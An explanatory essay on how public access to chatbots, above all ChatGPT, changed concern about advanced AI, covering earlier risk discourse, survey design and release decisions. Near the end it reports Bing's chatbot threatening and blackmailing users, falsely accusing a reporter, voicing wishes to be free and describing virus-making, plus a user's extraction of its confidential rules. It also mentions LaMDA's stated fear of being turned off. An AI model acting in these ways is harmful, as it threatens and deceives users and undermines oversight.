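# How public access to chatbots changed concern about the risks of advanced AI

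## Concern about advanced AI before November 2022

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, opened ChatGPT to the public. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that people use by typing or speaking to it in ordinary language. Within months the dangers of advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, whether or not it exists yet) had moved from a specialist subject to front pages, parliaments and opinion polls. The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed to this change, but scientists' warnings, heavy news coverage and stronger models all arrived in the same period, and a few people had worried about advanced AI for decades. To judge ChatGPT's effect, we need to know who was worried before its release, what worried them, and how concern is measured.

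### Language models and chatbots

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the mechanism. The model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to each token that could follow. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, compared this to a phone keyboard that suggests "restaurant" after "I want to go to the". A large language model makes the same kind of prediction, but it has billions of adjustable numbers and is trained on trillions of tokens. At that size, prediction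 is enough for translating, summarising and answering questions.

A bare language model only continues text. If given a question, it may return a list of similar questions, since that is a plausible continuation. To make a chatbot, developers set up alternating turns for the user and the model. They then place a hidden passage before the conversation, usually a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, so that the most likely continuation is a reply in that character. Commercial developers also train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, because without this step it is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text. Many people use "large language model" for the whole product, which *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes as confusing. The difference matters here because capable models existed for more than two years before most people had a good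 chatbot to talk to.

### The risks people had in mind

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. These categories group very different worries together. For example, malfunctions include both a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and an AI system that escapes human control.

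Loss of control, as that report defines it, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave them the opportunity. The tendency could come from a person who instructs a system to resist control, but people more often worry about misalignment, in which training leaves a system with goals that conflict with what its developers or users intended. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

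Catastrophic misuse occurs when an AI does what a user wants and the user intends serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. It can happen without the AI escaping human control.

Writers on the subject use the term "existential risk" for the worst outcomes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In arguments about AI, this usually means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

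Bias, job loss and invasion of privacy do not require advanced AI, and people were documenting harms of this kind well before 2022. Someone can worry about losing a job to AI and think talk of extinction absurd, or worry about extinction and not about jobs. The two kinds of concern are not entirely separate. Ord also writes of *risk factors*, conditions that would not themselves destroy humanity's prospects but make a catastrophe more likely, and present-day AI could be one of those.

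### A small community and its critics

Some founders of computing raised the possibility of losing control of machines. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take over. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a catastrophe in "the dominance of the machine", in an essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. The field of study came much later and is usually dated to a 2002 article on existential risks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Around the same time, the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was popularising concern about the dangers of AI in particular. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with making the topic respectable.

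Institutions formed around these ideas. The timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which astrophysicist Martin Rees, philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up in 2012. It also lists an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which many recognised AI experts signed in 2015. The letter made the mild claim that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, which a researcher could endorse without expecting a catastrophe.

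Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the people involved as a community with its own web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or believed in longtermism, the related view that the far future deserves great moral weight. Much of this activity took place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this separation freed researchers from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths.

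Ahmed and colleagues also argue that these ideas were already entering the mainstream in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, partly because Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was paying for organisations, research and media projects that spread them. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT was released.

Most of the public probably heard about the risks of advanced AI from celebrities, if at all. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about his new communication system, which included software that suggested his next word. The same article quoted the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat" and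 soon afterwards gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research. For balance, the BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who made an early chatbot named Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time", but acknowledged that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help, ignore or destroy them.

Other critics were blunter. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites a report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought Musk "exactly wrong" about AI, and a 2017 article that asked readers to change the conversation "before Elon Musk dooms us all". Researchers in what became known as AI ethics objected separately that attention to hypothetical catastrophes came at the expense of people whom existing systems were already harming. But mainstream researchers did not uniformly dismiss the risk, since many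 of those who answered a survey in mid-2022 gave a very bad outcome at least a small probability.

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found just over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate its optimism and mark specific hopes and fears. Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009, but optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. Only 231 paragraphs, under 3%, were marked as mentioning loss of control of AI. That count is probably too high, because a paragraph was included if even one reader marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five marked paragraphs did not express it.

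Still, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. A newspaper's coverage only roughly reflects its readers' concerns, and the New York Times has unusual readers, but fear of losing control of AI was clearly present and growing well before anyone could chat with a large language model.

### Capable models that few people could try

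In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The next year it announced GPT-3, a larger model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. Its users were mainly developers, who connected to it from their own programs. Getting good results took some skill. A standard method was to write a few examples of the task, such as sentences with their translations, and let the model continue the pattern.

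Ordinary people already used language models, mostly without noticing. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, reported that such models ran inside Google and Microsoft systems and that many start-ups were building on them. Google used the technology to finish people's sentences in Gmail, which gave them little reason to form a view about the future of humanity.

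Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had presented in a blog post in May 2021 but kept inside the company. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was assigned to test whether LaMDA's answers showed prejudice, for instance against particular religions. He then asked it about religion out of personal interest, and its replies included statements that it had a soul, sometimes felt lonely and feared being turned off. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to feel. In June 2022 the Washington Post ran the story, Lemoine published a transcript that spread widely, and Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Google fired him in July and called his claims "wholly unfounded", as Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022) reported.

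Almost all AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong. Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts" and pointed out that ELIZA, a simple program from the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, had also persuaded some people that it was human. The account that Shanahan and colleagues published a year later helps explain what probably happened. A chatbot takes on whatever role the conversation so far suggests, and its training text includes many stories about machines with inner lives. A user can steer it into such a role without meaning to, as Lemoine may have done by talking with it at length about souls.

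The researchers then argued over who was to blame. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused OpenAI and similar companies of encouraging the confusion by promoting their models as a path to human-like intelligence. Four months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted that large models might be "slightly conscious". Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, argued that the affair distracted from those harms.

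The public could not try LaMDA during this dispute. Readers had Lemoine's transcript and a statement from Google, but outsiders could check neither. Lemoine explained in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022) that the transcript combined several sessions, with some of the human side edited for readability and LaMDA's replies left unchanged. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that no one else had come away with Lemoine's impression. At the end of August, Google began offering LaMDA demonstrations through an app, but only to small groups of Android users in the United States who had joined a waiting list, according to Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen* (2022). The story had largely died down by then.

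The dispute was about whether a machine had feelings, and only indirectly about whether machines were dangerous, so it is weak evidence of how many people feared advanced AI. It is better evidence that an impressive chatbot had already made headlines around the world five months before ChatGPT, but the public had no way to use one.

### How surveys measure concern

"Concern about AI" can refer to at least four things. Awareness is whether people have heard of AI or of a particular danger. Worry is how troubled they say they are. Salience is how readily they think of the issue and how high they rank it against others. Support for policy is whether they want governments to act. This support can be high even among people who aren't worried, just as people can favour safety tests for medicines without being afraid of the medicines they take.

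The form of a survey question matters as much as its topic. A prompted question names AI as a possible danger and asks how worried the respondent is. An unprompted question asks about dangers or problems in general, so AI counts only if the respondent mentions it. For example, the polling company Gallup regularly asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list of answers.

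Suppose, to take an invented case, that a pollster puts four questions to the same 1,000 adults:

| Measure | Question | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | Have you heard anything about AI? | 850 say yes |
| Worry (prompted) | How worried are you that AI could escape human control? | 550 are very or somewhat worried |
| Salience (unprompted) | What is the most important problem facing the country? | 30 name AI |
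| Support for policy | Should the law require safety tests for powerful AI? | 700 say yes |

A survey of 1,000 adults could find that 55% fear losing control of AI but only 3% consider AI the country's main problem. If the 30 people who name AI are all among the 550 who are worried, the other 520 consider something else more pressing, such as prices or health care. If 90 people name AI a year later and 550 are still worried, then salience, the share who name AI as the main problem, has tripled while the number of worried people has stayed the same. Anyone who says that ChatGPT "raised concern" therefore has to specify which of these measures changed.

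Real experiments show the same effect, though it is smaller. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes how pollsters asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was on a list of five options, 58% chose it, and when there was no list, 35% volunteered it. The country was in a financial crisis, so the economy was already on voters' minds. The gap should be much wider for a subject that people seldom think about.

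Unprompted answers aren't necessarily more accurate. More people skip open questions, which take more effort, and a question that allows only one "most important" problem doesn't record the worries people rank second. Earlier questions also affect later answers, so a pollster who asks about AI first will hear more about it afterwards. Small changes in wording can also reverse a result. In January 2002, 34% of Americans in a Pew poll wanted the president to focus on foreign policy over domestic policy, but when the pollsters replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", the figure was 52%. Answers to questions about "AI" and "human extinction caused by AI" may differ at least as much, and someone who says they are worried about "AI" may be thinking only about jobs.

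A before-and-after comparison needs questions with the same wording and order. Even then, most polls use a new sample each time and can detect only the net change. If 100 of the 550 worried people stopped worrying and 100 others started, two such polls would show no change. A panel survey, which questions the same people again, would detect all 200 changes.

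## Release or hold back: the developers' choices in 2022 and early 2023

By the summer of 2022, Google had a chatbot that impressed its own staff, and so did Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded the year before. Both companies mostly kept their chatbots in-house. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the other two followed within four months. The three companies' leaders disagreed about whether public release makes advanced AI safer or more dangerous. People in the field had already had a similar argument in 2019, about a much weaker model.

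### The GPT-2 experiment

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing coherently for a page or so, but released only a version about 8% of the size of the full model. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same thing, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. It admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic and faced a similar choice there.

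Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt, since a few news outlets had been allowed to try the model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in The Gradient, asked for the full release. The digital rights group EFF argued that, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, hinting at dangers without backing the hints up was risky.

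OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers, including the start-up Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, had also kept their largest models private. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes one independent researcher, Conor Leahy, who announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI but later changed his mind. So for about six months some developers followed OpenAI's public decision to hold back, although no rule required them to. After August other groups released larger models, and in November OpenAI published the full GPT-2, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that releasing in stages had been worth doing and should be repeated.

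The lack of misuse shows little, because the full model was unavailable for nine months and OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable.

OpenAI's view of the GPT-2 release has changed. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company described its approach as "outsized caution" and traced it to an old belief that AI would jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, disputed this in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He said that nobody had based the decision on the idea of a sudden jump, and that releasing in steps while sharing lessons was the policy OpenAI still claimed to follow. The 2019 announcement supports his account of the decision, since OpenAI gave misuse as its reason.

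Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was moving towards dismissing concerns as alarmist and continuing to release models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that people who conclude only that OpenAI looked silly in 2019, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake, will be badly prepared for a model that really is dangerous.

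### Chatbots that stayed private, and two that failed

Google was still keeping LaMDA from most of the public. It had a lot to lose from an unreliable chatbot, because most of its revenue depended on people trusting its search results.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, was less cautious. In August 2022 it let Americans talk to BlenderBot 3, which soon repeated conspiracy theories and insulted Meta's chief executive. In mid-November it released Galactica, a model for scientific writing. Scientists quickly showed that Galactica produced convincing nonsense, including invented references, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. ChatGPT appeared less than two weeks later.

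ChatGPT wasn't the first chatbot from a large developer that people could try in 2022, but it was the first that a great many of them wanted to keep using. TIME gave much of the credit to OpenAI's use of human ratings in training, which kept ChatGPT from producing the kind of toxic output that had caused earlier chatbots to fail. Public access and the quality of the product both mattered, and it's hard to separate their effects on public opinion.

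Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was probably good enough to have had an effect similar to ChatGPT's. Anthropic disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained a first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research. Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, *Inside Anthropic*, dates the finished chatbot to that summer, about three months before ChatGPT. Anthropic then had roughly 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided against a release, although he knew it could make the company rich and famous.

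### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI nearly abandoned ChatGPT. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a team began building it in early 2022 because GPT-3 often failed to produce what users wanted, and conversation seemed a good source of feedback for training. But test users didn't know what to talk to it about, so OpenAI switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions, for which it lacked the right data. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the eventual release of the general chatbot as something like a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a similar account from Forbes, in which OpenAI's leaders put the chatbot aside in autumn 2022 and returned to it in November, when the alternatives had failed to catch on and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were attracting attention.

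The journalist Karen Hao also reports that OpenAI's leaders heard Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot, and set their own launch date to get there first. The rumour was false, since Anthropic was holding Claude back. According to reporting quoted in Willison (2023), OpenAI planned capacity for 100,000 users, the highest guess in a staff betting pool on the first week's numbers. Many employees didn't notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. More than a million people signed up within five days.

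These accounts are compatible, since Brockman's explains why OpenAI fell back on a general chatbot and Hao's explains why it hurried. Money may also have been a factor. OpenAI was raising funds at the time, and documents that Kahn saw projected a loss of about $545 million for 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence. According to The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to beat competitors and observe how people used the product.

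Nobody involved seems to have expected the release to change how the world thought about AI. Altman said afterwards that he would have predicted about a tenth of the hype. OpenAI later defended the release as a deliberate way to introduce society to a powerful technology, but if that had been the plan, the company would presumably have told its safety staff.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

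Altman defended releasing AI gradually, a policy known as iterative deployment, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. He argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived suddenly, society might get only one chance to handle it correctly. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Releasing a series of weaker systems first would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks, and would give governments time to regulate and economies time to adjust while the stakes were still fairly low. He also argued that planning everything in advance wouldn't work because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. The policy includes a claim about public opinion, that people will make better decisions about AI once they have used it.

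Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because deployment was "accelerating an unsafe race". He didn't explain how anyone would recognise such a shift. By the time he published, Google and Microsoft had both hurriedly announced chatbots, so one could argue that the race had already started.

Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Soares found the condition too vague to interpret. His main disagreement was about how AI will develop. He expected some sharp changes to come regardless of which chatbots people had used beforehand, so practice on weak systems wouldn't remove the problem of having only one chance. He also suspected that the argument was a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making models more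 capable. He welcomed Altman's promise to treat the risks as existential, but doubted that OpenAI would keep it. He also pointed out that researchers can learn a good deal by studying the insides of the models they already have.

A second objection holds even if AI develops gradually. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that under a real policy of gradual release, a company would release one system, then wait for society to adapt and for safety researchers to learn what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch another chatbot in February 2023, and it was about to announce GPT-4. In Alexander's view, nobody thought society had adapted to any of these.

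Alexander also argued that a chatbot that is safe in itself can do harm by speeding up AI development. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, which would leave safety researchers twenty years. After the recent releases, they expected it in 2031, which would leave eight. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but the shift toward an earlier date still worried him.

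In fairness to OpenAI, Alexander tried to work out what better arguments it might have:

- Careful developers who are ahead should save their lead. A two-year pause is worth more when there are dangerous systems to study than when there are only chatbots.
- Fast research now uses up the easy improvements in algorithms. Later progress would then depend on buying enormous computers, which is slow and easy to notice.
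- Some AI will eventually do something frightening. If that happens well before AI is powerful enough to be catastrophic, governments will have time to respond.

He wasn't convinced, because leads in AI had lasted only months and the safety researchers he knew already had plenty to study. All three arguments also depend on companies and governments behaving responsibly later, when they will be more tempted not to.

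Oddly, some of the best support for OpenAI's position comes from Amodei. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. Staff and government testers can look for problems before release, but they can't rule them out. If that's right, holding a model back also delays finding out what is wrong with it.

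How much this helps OpenAI depends on how large the steps are and whether mistakes can be undone. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit that description. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that the approach exposes the public to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them. ChatGPT was fairly weak by later standards. OpenAI's argument for releasing it seems strong to critics of GPT-2's delay, but weak to people who, like Soares, were thinking mainly about what would come afterwards.

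### Anthropic's case for holding back

Anthropic published its reasoning two weeks after Altman. *Core views on AI safety* warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. To avoid speeding up that progress, Anthropic left most of its work on making models more capable unpublished and was careful about demonstrating what its best models could do.

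But Anthropic also wanted to have advanced models. It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who study only small ones may miss both. Training Claude and keeping it private let Anthropic do this research without advertising the result. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had shrunk. Anthropic had made a promise of sorts not to go first, but it had never promised to wait until Claude was safe.

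Amodei has put more weight on the race in later interviews. He told Perrigo in 2024 that holding back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". At the CFR event he said Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was and partly because it didn't want to start a race. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic felt free to launch once another company had. NDTV reported that he thought "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

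Amodei runs a company that benefits from its reputation for caution, so his account of its motives deserves some scepticism. But the decision was expensive and is well documented.

### The choice as a game

Amodei also compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither betrays than if both do. He gave no numbers, but some invented ones show how the comparison works and where it stops fitting.

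Suppose developers A and B each have a chatbot ready. A developer that releases alone gains 4 points by capturing the market, and the other loses 1. If both release, each gains 1. Any release also starts a race that leaves less time for safety, so each developer loses 2 points, even if only one released.

| | B holds back | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 2 |
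| A releases | A: 2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B holds back, A scores 2 by releasing and 0 by holding back. If B releases, A scores −1 by releasing and −3 by holding back. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B, so both release and score −1, when they could have scored 0 by both holding back. If only A holds back, the race starts anyway and A gets its worst score, −3.

Now suppose that both developers rate the harm from a race higher, at 6. Releasing alone scores 4 − 6 = −2, which is worse than the 0 from both waiting, so each prefers to wait if the other does. But if B releases, A can no longer prevent the race, and A scores −5 by releasing too and −7 by waiting. A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If B waits with probability p, A's average score is −7(1 − p) from waiting and −2p − 5(1 − p) from releasing, so waiting is better only when p is more than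 one half.

Anthropic behaved more like a player in this second game, since it waited and released after another developer had. In a true prisoner's dilemma, it would have launched Claude in the summer of 2022. But the second game has a good outcome only if both developers think the race is harmful, and OpenAI's case for iterative deployment implies that they disagree about this. If early releases help society prepare, then the 6 should be small, or even a benefit, and releasing is right whatever competitors do.

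Restraint is more likely to fail when it is secret. If A holds back without telling anyone, B has to guess what A will do, and a rumour could push B's estimate of p below one half. B then releases, even though both developers would have preferred to wait. Something like this may have happened in November 2022, if Hao's account is right and if OpenAI would otherwise have waited, which is far from certain. A public statement from Anthropic that it had a chatbot and wouldn't launch first would at least have made the rumour harder to believe.

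In the first game, a public announcement by A that it would wait wouldn't have worked, because B does better by releasing anyway and now knows that it will have the market to itself. A has a better chance if it promises to wait as long as B waits and to launch immediately if B does. Suppose B launches, has the market to itself for a third of the period that matters, and shares it for the rest. Its average score is a third of 2 plus two thirds of −1, which is 0, the same as from waiting. With a shorter lead, B would do better to wait. But Claude came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, and if Amodei is right about the lost consumer market, OpenAI's lead lasted much longer than that.

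Competitors also learn from an announcement that a much better chatbot is possible, which may encourage them to build one. The announcement can look like advertising, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-2. And competitors have to believe it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a company can appear to behave well without doing so.

One remedy is for companies to make promises that would hurt them to break. In 2023 CSET published a report on these "costly signals", such as public commitments to test models, which would damage a company's reputation if it backed out. The report praised Anthropic for delaying Claude. Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the paper led to a conflict with Altman. Anthropic held back a model far more publicly in April 2026, when, according to DGI's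 *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page document about Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public.

When there are more than two developers, holding back chatbots delays public access only if all of them wait. In 2022 there were at least four developers, and Meta had already shown that it would not wait.

### How the competitors responded

Google reportedly declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT because it had a large search business to protect. By Kahn's figures, Google handled more than 90% of the world's searches and earned $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had about 3% of the market, so Microsoft could risk embarrassment for a chance at Google's business. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI.

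Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for Bing the next day. Google's promotional material showed Bard making a factual error, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Bing's chatbot soon had strange and hostile conversations with users. On 14 March Anthropic released Claude and OpenAI released GPT-4. Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list a week later, less than sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

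This looks a lot like the race Anthropic had feared. The evidence is strongest for Google, which had kept LaMDA from most of the public for nearly two years and then changed course in a few months. It is weaker for GPT-4, which OpenAI was already testing in January and would probably have released in 2023 anyway.

OpenAI's prediction was also fairly accurate. TIME noted that within months the American and British governments had announced major AI initiatives and the G7 group of wealthy democracies had agreed to coordinate on rules. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Governments started to pay attention while the systems were still fairly weak, as Altman had hoped, although scientists and executives were also issuing warnings by then. But society didn't get much time to adapt between releases.

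Anthropic's restraint probably did not slow anyone down. At most, it delayed the race by the time between Claude being ready for release and ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. That is about three months by Perrigo's dates, or perhaps six if Claude was ready in the spring. Even this assumes that a launch by a little-known company of 50 people would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, when OpenAI, which was larger and better known, was itself astonished by the reaction.

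Some people in the AI safety community suspect that OpenAI moved faster because its staff had heard about Claude. Kahn's chronology, in which OpenAI's team started work in early 2022, counts against the idea that Claude inspired ChatGPT. But rumours about Claude could still have affected the launch date, and Hao's account suggests that they did. If so, part of the pressure on OpenAI came from Anthropic's decision to build a leading chatbot. Critics whom Perrigo cites say more generally that Anthropic's models push competitors to move faster, however careful the company is.

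Accounts also differ on what Anthropic had committed to. Some people who talked with Amodei in 2022 came away believing that the company would never release a model better than those already available. Employees have since described this as the company's strategy at the time rather than a promise. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model on the market.

These decisions probably affected when public opinion changed more than how it changed. Several companies could build a good chatbot by late 2022, and each had reason to fear that another would launch first. Without ChatGPT, people would most likely have encountered a similar system from another developer, perhaps during 2023.

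## The first months of public use: December 2022 to March 2023

In a short Twitter thread quoted by Willison, Altman announced ChatGPT as an "early demo" with many limitations. A million people signed up in the first five days, and the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million in January. That would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

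The figure of 100 million users is a UBS estimate based on web traffic, not OpenAI's count. UBS used data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which estimated that an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day used the site in January, more than double December's average. Over 31 days that comes to about 400 million visits, counting each person once a day, so if both figures are right, the average user came on about four days of the month. Many users were probably just trying ChatGPT out.

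### Why a chat window made such a difference

Developers had been able to use similar models for some time. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models for developers were "fundamentally the same technology", apart from some training on human ratings. OpenAI's staff weren't very excited about ChatGPT because they had already finished training GPT-4, which was much stronger. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, told UC Berkeley's Manke that the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested the chatbot had liked it, but none had raved about it.

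Schulman thought the public took to ChatGPT mainly because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. It may also have made things up slightly less often. People also showed each other what to do with it. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) extracted 93,623 prompts from screenshots of ChatGPT conversations posted on Twitter. Users had asked for rap lyrics in the style of Eminem, rhymed poems, translations and recipes, and had asked whether COVID vaccines were safe.

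Anyone who saw a screenshot of a ChatGPT conversation could try the same request right away, for free and in ordinary language. To try GPT-3, people had needed to set up access and learn how to prompt it. Nobody has separated the effects of free access and the chat format, but together they let the public see what language models could already do.

The period from December to mid-March is unusually useful for judging the effect of access because the public's experience of AI changed far more than the technology did. After GPT-4 came out, stronger models became another possible explanation for any change in opinion.

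### The Bing conversations

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in early February. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old German student, soon got it to reveal its code name, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules, which he posted on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it thought of him. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reports that it listed his public details and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded it writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" before it deleted the message. The Associated Press report *Is Bing too belligerent?* describes a conversation about the chatbot's past mistakes in which it compared the reporter, O'Brien, to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a 1990s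 murder.

The best-known conversation was a two-hour exchange on 14 February between Bing's chatbot and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Roose published the transcript alongside his account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). At first the chatbot said it felt good about its rules and didn't want to change them. Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that contains our darkest impulses. The chatbot said it didn't know whether it had one. Roose asked it to imagine one and to be "as unfiltered as possible".

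The chatbot responded with a warning that this was only an experiment, followed by a long list of wishes that included "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive". When Roose pushed further, it described making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, until a safety filter apparently removed the message. After about an hour, it said that it was called Sydney and was in love with him, and insisted that he was unhappily married. When Roose changed the subject to buying a garden rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to saying it loved him.

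Later that year, Shanahan and colleagues published an account of chatbots as role-players. It fits the first half of Roose's conversation well, because he asked for a dark character and got one. It fits the second half less well, because he hadn't asked for a declaration of love and spent much of an hour trying to change the subject. Roose suggested that the model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his earlier questions had made strange answers more likely, but he accepted that nobody might ever know the reason.

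### Microsoft's response

In its first public explanation, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It also reported that 71% of testers' ratings of the answers were positive. Microsoft soon limited testers to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, which announced the limits, reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft later raised the limit to six exchanges per conversation and let users choose a more precise or more creative style.

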